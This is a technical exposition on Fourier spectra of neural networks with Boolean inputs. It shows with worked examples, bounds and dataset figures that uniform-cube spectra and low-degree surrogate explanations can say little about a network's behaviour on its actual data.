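# How inputs outside the training data shape the Fourier spectrum of a trained network

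## Boolean inputs, Fourier spectra and the data a network has seen

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, a method from mathematics and theoretical computer science, rewrites a function of a string of bits as a weighted sum of parities, each of which is the product of some of the input bits. The weights make up the function's spectrum, which shows how much the function depends on single bits, pairs, triples and so on. A neural network with binary inputs is such a function, so it also has a spectrum. Researchers use these spectra to describe what networks learn and to explain their outputs.

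Each weight in the spectrum is an average over every possible bit string, all counted equally, but the training data contains very few of these strings. For example, a classifier of black-and-white pictures returns an answer for any pattern of pixels. The vast majority of these patterns look like television static, and each one counts as much in the average as a real picture.

### From pixels, categories and words to bits

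Researchers usually write a bit as +1 or -1 instead of 1 or 0 because this makes multiplication easier to work with. The set of all $2^n$ strings of $n$ such bits is the Boolean cube. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels is one point of the cube with $n = 784$, and a network that maps such images to a class score is a function $f$ on that cube. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, point out that the map from an image's pixels to its label is always a Boolean function, since a computer stores everything as bits, though its structure is hard to describe.

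One-hot coding turns a category into bits by giving each possible value its own bit and setting exactly one of them to 1. A colour that can be red, green or blue takes three bits. Only three of the eight possible three-bit strings represent a colour, but the network also computes an output for the other five.

For text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for explaining language models, uses a different encoding. It starts from one fixed text and assigns each word a bit that records whether the word is kept or replaced with a mask symbol. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words and so 64 versions, and the model's score for positive sentiment is a function on the 64 corresponding bit strings. Only the string that keeps every word represents the sentence as someone wrote it. Because the bits record only which words are kept, each new text defines a new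 function. Sentences, retrieved documents or image patches can take the place of words.

### Parities and the Fourier expansion

Choose a subset $S$ of the $n$ positions. The parity on $S$ is the product of the bits in it,

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

which equals +1 when an even number of those bits are -1, and -1 otherwise. The number of bits in $S$ is the parity's degree. The empty subset gives the constant 1, of degree 0. (Papers that write bits as 0 and 1 use $(-1)^{\sum_{i \in S} x_i}$, which is the same function in other clothes.)

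The basic theorem, which O'Donnell (2021) proves at the start of a textbook on the subject, is that every real-valued function on the cube is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} f(x)\, \chi_S(x).$$

The Fourier coefficient of $f$ on $S$, written $\hat f(S)$, is the average of $f$ times the parity under the uniform distribution, which gives every string probability $2^{-n}$. When $f$ takes only the values +1 and -1, the coefficient is the share of strings on which $f$ and the parity agree, minus the share on which they disagree. We call the full list of coefficients the uniform spectrum, as a reminder that the averages are taken under the uniform distribution.

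The formula for the coefficients works because the product of two different parities averages to zero over the cube. Every bit the two parities share drops out of the product, because $x_i^2 = 1$, which leaves the parity on the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets. If the parities differ, at least one bit remains, and a parity on at least one bit is +1 on half the strings and -1 on the other half. A parity times itself is always 1. So when the expansion of $f$ is multiplied by $\chi_S$ and averaged, every term vanishes except $\hat f(S)$. This requires all strings to count equally. Under any other distribution, at least one nonempty parity has a nonzero average, so some products of different parities no longer average to zero.

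The Fourier coefficients of the majority of three bits can be computed by hand. Bit 1 agrees with the majority on six of the eight strings and disagrees only when both other bits oppose it, so its coefficient is $6/8 - 2/8 = 1/2$. By symmetry, bits 2 and 3 have the same coefficient. The coefficient on each pair is zero, because flipping all three bits reverses the majority but leaves a product such as $x_1x_2$ unchanged, so the contributions of each string and its flipped counterpart cancel. The constant term is zero for the same reason. The only remaining coefficient is the one on the parity of all three bits.

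| Strings | How many | Majority | $x_1x_2x_3$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bits +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| One bit -1 | 3 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| Two bits -1 | 3 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| All bits -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |

The average of the last column, counting each row as often as it occurs, is $(1 - 3 - 3 + 1)/8 = -1/2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3\right).$$

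### Parseval's identity and weight by degree

Square the expansion of $f$, average over the cube, and the same cancellation removes all the cross terms. The result is Parseval's identity:

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x f(x)^2 = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2.$$

The squared coefficients are the function's spectral weights. For a function with values +1 and -1, the left side is 1, so the weights add up to 1. The weight at degree $k$ is the sum of the weights of all subsets of size $k$. Majority has four weights of 1/4, three at degree 1 and one at degree 3, so its weight is 3/4 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, write this as the degree profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), with the highest degree first.

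Parseval's identity also gives the error from approximating $f$ with a simpler function $g$. The mean squared error, again averaged over the whole cube, equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. If $g$ is $f$ with some parities deleted, the error is exactly the weight of the deleted parities. For example, deleting the cubic term from majority gives a mean squared error of 1/4.

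### Influence, or why sensitivity and degree go together

O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, introduces influence through an election. If $f$ is the voting rule and everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin, the influence of voter $i$ is the probability that changing their vote changes the winner. For a network with a yes-or-no output, the influence of bit $i$ is the probability that flipping that bit changes the output on a uniformly random input.

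The spectrum contains this number. Flipping bit $i$ reverses the sign of every parity that includes $i$ and leaves the rest alone. Half the difference between $f$ before and after the flip is therefore the sum of just those terms of the expansion that include $i$. For a function with values +1 and -1, the square of that half-difference is 1 where the flip matters and 0 where it does not, so averaging the square and using Parseval's identity gives

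$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \sum_{S \ni i} \hat f(S)^2.$$

Now add up the influences of all the bits. A subset with three members turns up in three of the sums, a subset with ten members in ten, and so the total influence is

$$I(f) = \sum_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \sum_S |S|\, \hat f(S)^2.$$

The left side is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all input strings. The right side is the average degree of the spectral weight. A function whose output is unchanged by most flips must therefore have most of its weight at low degrees. The same formula holds for functions with other real values if a bit's influence is defined as the average of the squared half-difference between the outputs before and after flipping it.

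For the majority function on three bits, counting flips and summing Fourier weights give the same average sensitivity. No single flip changes the output at the two unanimous strings, and exactly two flips do at each of the other six, so the average is $12/8 = 3/2$. The Fourier weight is $3/4$ at degree 1 and $1/4$ at degree 3, which gives $1 \times 3/4 + 3 \times 1/4 = 3/2$.

O'Donnell lists the total influence of some larger functions. A function that copies one bit has total influence 1, the parity of all $n$ bits has $n$, and the majority of $n$ bits has roughly $0.8\sqrt{n}$. The logical AND of $n$ bits has $n2^{1-n}$, which is about 0.00004 for twenty bits. At the one string where all twenty bits are true, flipping any bit changes the output, so AND is as sensitive there as a function can be. The average is still tiny because that string is one of about a million.

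### Low-degree surrogates

A network on 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ Fourier coefficients, too many for anyone to read. Researchers hope that a few of them are enough to approximate the network well. A low-degree surrogate approximates the network using only parities of small degree, and usually only a few of those. A researcher then offers the surrogate as an explanation of the network.

One reason for wanting such a thing is that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once, according to psychological research cited in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026). Koriche and Bounia use Fourier coefficients to find their own explanations, which are small sets of features that mostly determine a classifier's label.

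Explanations that score each word separately also leave things out. In "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Kang and colleagues show that methods that score words one at a time assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails" and miss how the two words interact. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the prediction were positive when both words or neither were present, and negative when only one was. The function would then be the parity of those two bits, and both single-word coefficients would be zero. A surrogate with degree-2 terms would capture the interaction.

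A surrogate limited to low degree can still be large, since a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and over 166 million triples. SPEX avoids listing them by choosing its masks so that a decoding algorithm, borrowed from error-correcting codes, can find the large coefficients directly. This works only if the large coefficients are few and of low degree. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies and their own experiments as evidence that deep networks meet this condition, and report that the important parities usually involve fewer than five inputs. The follow-up paper, *ProxySPEX* (2025), reports that about 200 coefficients often match the output of sentiment classification and image captioning models as faithfully as a much larger set.

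Whether a surrogate represents a network faithfully depends on the inputs on which the two are compared, and general accounts of explanation leave the choice of inputs to the user. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the black box with high fidelity on a suitable region of the input space. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the user chooses a probability distribution over the queries that the surrogate has to answer.

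### Fidelity on the cube and fidelity on the data

Let $D$ be a distribution over bit strings and let $\mu_D$ be the mean of $f$ under it. The usual score for a surrogate $g$ is

$$R^2_D = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[(f(x) - \mu_D)^2\right]}.$$

A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network on every input that $D$ can produce. A score of 0 means it does no better than always predicting $\mu_D$, and a negative score means it does worse.

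When $D$ is uniform, this is uniform fidelity. Kang and colleagues define a surrogate's faithfulness this way, with sums over all $2^n$ masks, and estimate it from 10,000 random masks per text. If the surrogate is a truncated Fourier expansion that keeps the constant term, then by Parseval's identity its uniform fidelity is the share of the network's nonconstant Fourier weight that it retains. For example, majority without its cubic term has uniform fidelity 3/4.

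When $D$ is the distribution of the data, the formula gives on-data fidelity. The strings that can occur in the data form the data support, which is usually a tiny part of the cube, and all other strings are off-data inputs. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports an on-data score for a network that predicts medical insurance costs from ordinary numerical inputs rather than bits. A linear surrogate for the network scored 0.9186 against the network's predictions on the dataset, but did less well against the actual costs. Both kinds of fidelity measure agreement with the network, whether or not its predictions are correct.

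A surrogate can have an on-data fidelity of 1 and a uniform fidelity of 0, even in a toy case. Suppose the network computes the majority of three bits and the surrogate is $x_1$. They disagree on two of the cube's eight strings, with a squared error of 4 on each, so the mean squared error is 1. The variance of majority is also 1, so uniform fidelity is 0. But if bits 1 and 2 are always equal in the data, and each value is equally common, then $x_1$ equals the majority on every input in the data and on-data fidelity is 1.

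A surrogate can also have high fidelity on uniform inputs but low fidelity on the data. Suppose a network outputs $x_1$, except when ten particular other bits are all +1, when it outputs $-x_1$. The surrogate $x_1$ is wrong on one string in 1,024, so its uniform fidelity is 0.996. If those ten bits are corner pixels that are white (+1) in every image in the data, and $x_1$ is +1 in half the images, the surrogate is wrong on every image and its on-data fidelity is -3.

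Researchers who work with Fourier expansions disagree about whether the expansion should follow the distribution of the data. In *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) describe a distributional mismatch, because the standard expansion amounts to assuming that each input bit is an independent toss of a fair coin, which is plainly false in ordinary machine learning. One-hot features and small datasets leave most of the cube unobserved, so they want a decomposition that follows the data. Koriche and Bounia argue that because a dataset covers a negligible fraction of the input space, an explanation fitted to it may miss the true logic of the classifier, including interactions that show up only when a substantial part of the space is considered. They therefore work with distributions that give every input some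 probability, though not necessarily an equal one.

Someone who wants to know what function the training produced has reason to side with Koriche and Bounia, but the network's behaviour on random noise is less useful to someone who relies on its answers to real inputs. Both need to know whether a spectrum computed under the uniform distribution describes the network's behaviour on real inputs or on all the others.

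## Theory: how much of a uniform spectrum the data can account for

A Fourier coefficient is an average over the whole cube, so it splits into an average over the data support and an average over the off-data inputs, each weighted by its share of the strings. These shares limit how much of a uniform spectrum can come from a network's behaviour on real data.

### The two parts of a coefficient

Let $X$ be the data support and let $\mu = |X|/2^n$ be the fraction of the cube that it fills. (This $\mu$ has nothing to do with the mean $\mu_D$ in the formula for fidelity.) Then

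$$\hat f(S) = \mu\, a_S + (1-\mu)\, b_S,$$

where $a_S$ is the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the strings in $X$ and $b_S$ is the same average over the strings outside it. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, separate the same two sums in a method for finding groups of neurons that jointly drive a network's output.

Suppose the outputs of $f$ lie between -1 and 1, and someone replaces its output on every string in $X$ with another value in that range, leaving the rest of the function alone. Call the result $f'$. The off-data average $b_S$ stays where it was. The on-data average $a_S$ can move by at most 2, from one end of its range to the other, so

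$$|\hat f'(S) - \hat f(S)| \le 2\mu.$$

Parseval's identity gives the total over all coefficients. Off the data the two functions are equal, and on the data their squared difference is at most 4, so

$$\sum_S \left(\hat f'(S) - \hat f(S)\right)^2 = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x \in X} \left(f'(x) - f(x)\right)^2 \le 4\mu.$$

Both bounds are tight. If $f$ equals $\chi_S$ on the data and $f'$ equals $-\chi_S$ on the data, the coefficient on $S$ changes by exactly $2\mu$. If $f$ takes only the values +1 and -1 and $f'$ reverses the sign of $f$ everywhere on the data, the squared changes in the coefficients sum to exactly $4\mu$. Each coefficient contributes at most $4\mu^2$ to that sum, so the reversal must change at least $1/\mu$ coefficients.

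Similar limits apply to the summaries of a spectrum that researchers often report instead of single coefficients. For a function with values +1 and -1, the average degree of the spectral weight is the total influence. Rewriting the function on $X$ can change the effect of a single-bit flip only if the flip starts or ends in $X$, so the average degree moves by at most $2n\mu$. The weight in any chosen range of degrees has a looser bound. Its change is the sum of $(\hat f' - \hat f)(\hat f' + \hat f)$ over that range, which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits to $\sqrt{4\mu \cdot 4} = 4\sqrt{\mu}$.

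### Coverage of real datasets

Ferrere and colleagues list six datasets and the number of bits in each row after one-hot coding. A seventh comes from *Learning Boolean functions with concentrated spectra* (Mixon and Peterson, 2015), which shrinks the handwritten zeros and ones of MNIST to black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. Dividing the number of rows by $2^n$ gives the share of the cube that each dataset covers.

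| Dataset | One row is | Bits | Rows | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | a variant of a fluorescent protein | 13 | 8,192 | 1 |
| MNIST zeros and ones, 5 by 5 | an image of a digit | 25 | 12,665 | at most $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| SGEMM | a configuration of a matrix multiplication program | 40 | 241,600 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| kr-vs-kp | a chess endgame position | 35 | 3,196 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
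| GB1 | a variant of a protein | 80 | 149,361 | $1 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| Mushrooms | a description of a mushroom | 116 | 8,124 | $1 \times 10^{-31}$ |
| avGFP | a variant of green fluorescent protein | 233 | 54,025 | $4 \times 10^{-66}$ |

If a classifier for the chess positions has outputs between -1 and 1, reversing its prediction on all 3,196 rows would change each of its 34 billion Fourier coefficients by at most 0.0000002. The average degree would change by less than 0.00001, and the weight in any range of degrees by at most about 0.001.

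The rows are only a sample, and the data support also contains positions nobody recorded. These would matter only if the support were enormous. About 172 million of the 35-bit strings would have to be possible inputs before the data could move a coefficient by 0.01.

For GB1, the encoding limits the support. Each row records one of 20 amino acids at each of four positions, so only $20^4 = 160{,}000$ points of the cube are valid one-hot codes. The dataset contains 93% of them, but that is only about one part in $10^{19}$ of the cube, and adding the missing 7% would hardly change that fraction.

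The Entacmaea dataset is the exception because it has one row for each of the $2^{13}$ combinations of 13 two-way choices. The data distribution is therefore uniform, and there are no inputs outside the dataset to affect the spectrum.

Of the other cases, the reduced MNIST images cover the largest share of the possible inputs. Mixon and Peterson started from the hypothesis that functions which deep networks learn well have concentrated Fourier spectra. They fitted a classifier to the images that takes the sign of a weighted sum of 150 parities, each of degree at most 3. It misclassified 28 of 3,800 held-out images, or 0.74%. This is good evidence that a small number of low-degree parities is enough to classify the images, but it doesn't cover the other 99.96% of the 33.6 million possible patterns, which account for nearly all of a uniform spectrum.

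The argument so far assumes bounded outputs. If the outputs lie between $-M$ and $M$, the two bounds become $2M\mu$ and $4M^2\mu$, but a network's raw scores may have no fixed limit. To see how large the scores on real inputs must be to make up for their rarity, let $A$ be the root-mean-square output on the data and $B$ the root-mean-square output on all other strings. The data then contribute $\mu A^2$ to the total spectral weight, and the other strings contribute $(1-\mu)B^2$. At the coverage of kr-vs-kp, the two contributions are equal when $A$ is about 3,300 times $B$, so a network with scores of around 10 on random strings would need scores of around 33,000 on chess positions. For GB1, $A$ would have to be nearly 3 billion times $B$.

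### A surrogate can fail in either direction

Two explicit functions show how far the uniform spectrum and the on-data behaviour can come apart.

Let the first function equal some parity $\chi_T$ on the data and 0 elsewhere. Its coefficient on $T$ is $\mu$, no other coefficient is larger, and the squared coefficients sum to $\mu$. At the coverage of kr-vs-kp, a search for coefficients above $10^{-6}$ would find none. A surrogate that always outputs 0 misses the parity completely on the data, where its mean squared error is 1, but its error over the whole cube is only $\mu$.

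A low $R^2$ would be a warning here, because $R^2$ divides the error by the function's variance, which is just as small. The warning disappears if the function is $x_1$ instead of 0 off the data and is still $\chi_T$ on the data. If $\chi_T$ is +1 on half of the data and agrees with $x_1$ on half of it, the surrogate $x_1$ has a uniform fidelity of about $1 - 2\mu$, which is 0.9999998 for kr-vs-kp, but an on-data fidelity of -1.

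The second function equals $x_1$ on the data and the parity of all $n$ bits on all other inputs. Its coefficient on the full parity is at least $1 - 2\mu$, so parities of lower degree together account for at most $4\mu$ of the spectral weight. Judged by its uniform spectrum, the function is about as complicated as a function can be. Flipping any bit almost always changes the output, and no surrogate below degree $n$ has a uniform fidelity noticeably above 0, even though $x_1$ alone matches the function perfectly on the data.

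Both constructions work for any dataset that leaves most of the cube empty. A later section covers experiments on whether training produces functions like these.

Reing and colleagues deliberately set the function to 0 on every off-data input, so that each coefficient becomes $\mu a_S$ and only data inputs enter the sum. To illustrate a difficulty, they use a function of five bits whose data support has four strings. In all four, bit 5 is +1, bits 3 and 4 both equal the product of bits 1 and 2, and the output equals bit 3. Although $x_3$ alone gives the output on the data, the zero-filled function has eight coefficients of 1/8, on parities that range from $x_3$ to the product of all five bits.

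The count of eight coefficients follows from a formula in O'Donnell's textbook. The function that is 1 on a set defined by $k$ independent parity conditions, and 0 elsewhere, has exactly $2^k$ nonzero coefficients, each of size $2^{-k}$. Here $k = 3$, and multiplying by $x_3$ only changes which parities the coefficients belong to. Reing and colleagues trace the extra coefficients to redundant bits and add a step that filters them out. The zeros also affect the spectrum. A function that is $x_3$ on four strings and 0 on the other 28 changes abruptly at the edge of the data, and it needs high-degree terms to cancel $x_3$ everywhere else. Filling the rest of the cube with zeros is therefore also a choice of off-data behaviour that shapes the spectrum.

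### From uniform error to on-data error

High uniform fidelity does guarantee something about the data if it is high enough. Suppose the data distribution gives every string in $X$ the same probability. The squared errors on $X$ cannot add up to more than the squared errors on the whole cube, so

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left(f(x)-g(x)\right)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2^n}{|X|}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\left(f(x)-g(x)\right)^2 .$$

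The on-data error is at most the uniform error divided by $\mu$. If some real inputs are more common than others, the bound is instead the uniform error times the largest value of $2^n D(x)$, where $D(x)$ is the probability of string $x$ in the data. This factor is at least $1/\mu$.

The previous section's example with ten white corner pixels meets the bound exactly if every string with those ten bits at +1 is equally likely in the data. The surrogate's uniform error was $4/1024$, the data support was $1/1024$ of the cube, and the on-data error was 4.

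When outputs lie between -1 and 1, the squared error cannot exceed 4, so the bound adds no information once the uniform error reaches $4\mu$. The bound is useful when the data fill a fair part of the cube. A colour coded in three bits uses 3 of 8 strings, so the on-data error is at most 8/3 times the uniform error. For kr-vs-kp the factor is almost 11 million, so guaranteeing an on-data error of 0.01 would require a uniform error below $10^{-9}$.

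Ordinary sampling could not confirm such a figure. The SPEX experiments used 10,000 random strings per text. At the coverage of kr-vs-kp, the chance that a sample of that size includes even one row of the dataset is less than one in a thousand, so a surrogate that was wrong on every chess position would almost certainly pass a test on that sample.

### Functions of exactly low degree

The first kind of failure requires parities of high degree, even if only in tiny amounts. The reason is a lemma in O'Donnell's textbook: a polynomial of degree at most $k$ that is not identically zero is nonzero on at least a $2^{-k}$ fraction of the cube.

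The proof is by induction on the number of bits. Setting the last bit $x_n$ to +1 and to -1 gives two polynomials in the remaining bits. If neither is zero everywhere, each is nonzero on at least $2^{-k}$ of its half of the cube, and the claim follows. If one is zero everywhere, say the one for $x_n = -1$, the original polynomial is $(1 + x_n)\,r$, where $r$ does not involve $x_n$ and has degree at most $k-1$. Then $r$ is nonzero on at least $2^{-(k-1)}$ of the other half, which is $2^{-k}$ of the whole cube. The AND of $k$ bits, written with values 1 and 0, reaches this minimum.

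Suppose $f$ and $g$ both have degree at most $k$. Their difference also has degree at most $k$, so if they are not identical, they differ on at least a $2^{-k}$ fraction of the cube. If they differ only on the data, then $\mu \ge 2^{-k}$. This requires $k \ge 24$ for the 3,196 rows of the chess dataset kr-vs-kp, and $k \ge 63$ for GB1. Two functions of degree at most 23 that agree on every string outside the chess dataset must therefore also agree inside it.

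Some trained models meet this condition. For kr-vs-kp, Ferrere and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of 100 decision trees, and limited each tree to a depth of 5, meaning at most five successive questions. Each tree therefore has degree at most 5, and so does their average. If two such forests differ anywhere, they must differ on at least 1/32 of the cube.

For functions of exactly low degree there is also a better way to carry an error from the cube to the data. Let $N_k$ be the number of parities of degree at most $k$. The difference $f - g$ at any string is a sum of at most $N_k$ coefficients, each with a plus or minus sign. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most $N_k$ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which is the uniform error. Hence, at every string $x$,

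$$\left(f(x)-g(x)\right)^2 \le N_k \cdot \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{y}\left(f(y)-g(y)\right)^2.$$

This holds for any data distribution, however few strings it uses. With 35 bits, the new factor is $N_2 = 631$ at degree 2 and $N_5 = 384,168$ at degree 5. It is smaller than the factor of 10.8 million from the coverage of kr-vs-kp through degree 7.

A neural network has no such limit on its degree. Its spectrum usually has a tail, meaning small but nonzero coefficients on parities of high degree. The inequality controls the low-degree part of the network, but the tail is bounded only by the factor $1/\mu$. A tail with a ten-millionth of the spectral weight would be too small to detect in any measurement over the cube, yet it is enough to reverse a quarter of the network's answers on the chess positions. A network with low uniform error can therefore still have high error on the data, unless something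 else keeps the tail small there.

### Low-degree approximation under other distributions

Learning theorists face a version of this problem, and their standard tool is the low-degree algorithm. It estimates all coefficients up to some degree from random labelled examples, adds up the corresponding parities weighted by those estimates, and takes the sign of the result. It succeeds when the unknown function has little weight at higher degrees. O'Donnell's textbook proves that decision trees with $s$ leaves have all but $\varepsilon$ of their weight at degrees up to $\log_2(s/\varepsilon)$. It proves a similar result for constant-depth circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers.

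Although these tails shrink fast, keeping the uniform error small after division by $\mu$ can require a degree higher than the number of input bits. For a tree with 100 leaves and an on-data error of 0.01 on kr-vs-kp, the required degree is $\log_2(100/(0.01\mu))$, or about 37, while the inputs have only 35 bits.

Another approach is to refit the polynomial under the new distribution. Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer (2009), in *Polynomial regression under arbitrary product distributions*, showed that every learning result based on the low-degree algorithm carries over, almost unchanged, to any distribution in which the bits are independent, even if the bits are biased. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, call this independence assumption arguably unrealistic, since much of the richness of real data lies in correlations between features.

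Their own theorem covers distributions that a decision tree of depth $d$ can split into simple pieces, such as ones with independent bits, and the running time grows as $n^{O(d)}$. This is practical if a handful of bits explain the correlations. One-hot codes require a deep tree because it has to test one value after another until it finds the one that is set, which can take 19 tests at each of the four GB1 positions.

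Two papers from 2026 study correlated bits directly. In *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues (2026) consider Ising models, in which the probability of a string depends on a bias for each bit and a coupling for each pair. They show that if the couplings are weak enough, function classes with low-degree approximations under the uniform distribution also have them under the Ising model, at almost the same degree.

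Their main condition, the pinned Poincaré condition, requires the variance of any function to be at most a constant times the total variance produced by redrawing each bit separately from its distribution given all the others. This must remain true after fixing any set of bits to any values. One-hot data violate the condition for every constant. The other 19 bits at a GB1 position determine the remaining bit, so redrawing it produces no variance, but functions of the amino acid can still vary.

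The degrees in these results can also be too large to be useful. A yes-or-no network with one hidden layer of $m$ on-off units is a function of $m$ linear classifiers, for which the degree is of order $m^2/\varepsilon^2$. With ten units and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the degree is around 10,000, far more than the number of bits in any dataset in the table.

*Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the hard-core model, which forbids some strings. The bits sit on the vertices of a graph, two neighbours cannot both be +1, and an allowed string has probability proportional to $\lambda$ raised to its number of +1 bits. If every vertex has at most $\Delta$ neighbours and $\lambda$ is below $1/(\Delta-1)$ by a fixed margin, constant-depth circuits have low-degree approximations under this distribution.

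The proof reduces the problem to one with independent inputs. A sampling procedure turns a long list of independent random marks into a string from the model. The older theory then gives a low-degree approximation of the circuit's output as a function of the marks. A second procedure recovers suitable marks from a given string. Each mark depends on only a few bits of the string, so the approximation still has low degree when written in terms of the bits.

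This theorem proves that small coverage alone does not rule out low-degree approximation. If 100 bits are arranged in a row and no two neighbours may both be +1, the allowed strings make up less than a billionth of the cube, yet the theorem still applies for $\lambda$ below 1. The theorem again does not cover one-hot codes. If at most one of twenty bits may be +1, the graph has $\Delta = 19$, so $\lambda$ has to stay below 1/18. At that value the model leaves all twenty bits unset almost half the time, whereas a one-hot code always sets exactly one.

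All these theorems give a polynomial fitted to the new distribution. A researcher who has a network's uniform spectrum has a different polynomial, and needs to know whether it still works on the data.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies a learner that gets labelled examples from a training distribution, which may be uniform on the cube, and unlabelled examples from an arbitrary test distribution. The learner either stops or returns a classifier with guaranteed low error on the test distribution, and it must usually return one when the two distributions are the same.

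The guarantee depends on a transfer lemma. The squared difference of two polynomials of degree $k$ is a polynomial of degree at most $2k$, so its average under any distribution depends only on that distribution's moments up to degree $2k$. On the cube, these moments are the averages of parities. Under the uniform distribution, every nonempty parity averages to zero. If those up to degree $2k$ also average to nearly zero on the test data, then two degree-$k$ polynomials with bounded coefficients are about as far apart on the test data as on the cube. The test data need not cover much of the cube. For example, coding theory gives sets of 4,096 strings of 35 bits on which every parity of degree 1 to 4 averages to exactly zero. On such a set, the squared distance between any two degree-2 polynomials is the same as on all 34 billion strings.

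The function to approximate is generally not a low-degree polynomial, so Klivans and colleagues need a second condition. There must be two polynomials of degree $k$, one at or below the function everywhere and one at or above it, with a small average squared gap between them under the training distribution. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) contrasts these sandwiching polynomials with the usual approximating polynomials, which only have to be close on average. Those may be badly wrong on a rare set of strings, and the data could consist of exactly those strings. Sandwiching polynomials must bound the function at every string, so the gap between them limits the function's tail everywhere. Because the gap is a polynomial, its average also carries over to the data.

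Decision trees, intersections of linear classifiers and small shallow formulas have such sandwiches under the uniform distribution. The guarantee is harder to achieve for monotone functions, whose output never falls when a bit rises. Known algorithms learn them under the uniform distribution in time roughly $2^{\sqrt n}$ for a fixed error, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with their guarantee under distribution shift needs time exponential in $n$. Functions that are easy to learn under the uniform distribution can therefore still be hard to learn with a guarantee when the distribution shifts.

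Real datasets tend to fail the moment condition at degree 1. Under the uniform distribution, every bit averages 0. In GB1, exactly one of the twenty bits at each position is +1, so those bits average -0.9 in every row. A pixel that is white in every image also has a nonzero average.

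## Theory: different spectra for the same behaviour on the data

The data contribute little to a uniform spectrum and do not determine it. A function's values on the data support can be fixed while its values on all other strings remain free. Each choice of those other values gives an extension, a function on the whole cube that takes the given values on the data, and each extension has its own spectrum. Two networks can therefore agree on every real input even if one uses only single bits and the other uses only products of two bits.

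### Three bits and one constraint

Suppose that $x_1x_2x_3 = 1$ for every input in the data. Four of the eight strings qualify, namely the one without any -1 and the three with two of them. Multiplying both sides of the constraint by $x_3$ gives $x_1x_2 = x_3$, so on the data the function

$$f_a(x) = a\,x_3 + (1-a)\,x_1x_2$$

equals $x_3$ for every number $a$. On the other four strings $x_1x_2 = -x_3$, and $f_a$ equals $(2a-1)\,x_3$.

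| $a$ | Function | On the data | Off the data | Weight at degree 1 | Weight at degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_3$ | $x_3$ | $x_3$ | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | $x_1x_2$ | $x_3$ | $-x_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | $(x_3 + x_1x_2)/2$ | $x_3$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The outputs on the data don't determine whether the function copies one bit or multiplies two. They don't determine the influences either. Bit 3 is the only bit with any influence at $a = 1$, but it has none at $a = 0$. Measuring a bit's influence requires comparing inputs that differ only in that bit, and the data contains no such pair because flipping a single bit reverses the sign of $x_1x_2x_3$.

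The functions $f_a$ are only some of the extensions, since the four off-data values can be chosen independently. For example, the function that equals $x_3$ on the data and $x_1$ everywhere else is $(x_1 + x_3 + x_1x_2 - x_2x_3)/2$, which has half its weight at degree 1 and half at degree 2.

The on-data behaviour does determine the lowest possible degree of an extension. Here it is 1, because a constant cannot match $x_3$. Abbe and colleagues single out the min-degree interpolator, the extension with the least possible weight at the highest degree, then the least possible at the next degree, and so on down. In the three-bit case it is $x_3$. The min-degree interpolator is always unique. If there were two, they would have the same weight at every degree, and their average would be an extension with less weight at some degree and more at none, so neither would be minimal.

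Comparing only the highest degree of each extension would not be enough to pick one. If bits 1 and 2 are always equal in the data, $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are extensions of the same function and both have degree 1, but their weights are 4 and 2. The next section covers experiments on whether training leads networks to the min-degree interpolator.

### Which parities coincide

Two different parities are aliased if they are equal, up to sign, on every input in the data. This happens exactly when their product is constant on the data. The product is itself a parity, so the parities that are constant on the data determine all the aliases.

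Suppose the list contains $k$ independent parities, meaning none is a product of the others. Their products, including the empty one, are $2^k$ constant parities. Multiplying $\chi_S$ by each of these gives every parity that coincides with $\chi_S$. The $2^n$ parities therefore fall into $2^{n-k}$ groups of $2^k$. In the three-bit case $k = 1$, and the groups are $\{1, x_1x_2x_3\}$, $\{x_1, x_2x_3\}$, $\{x_2, x_1x_3\}$ and $\{x_3, x_1x_2\}$.

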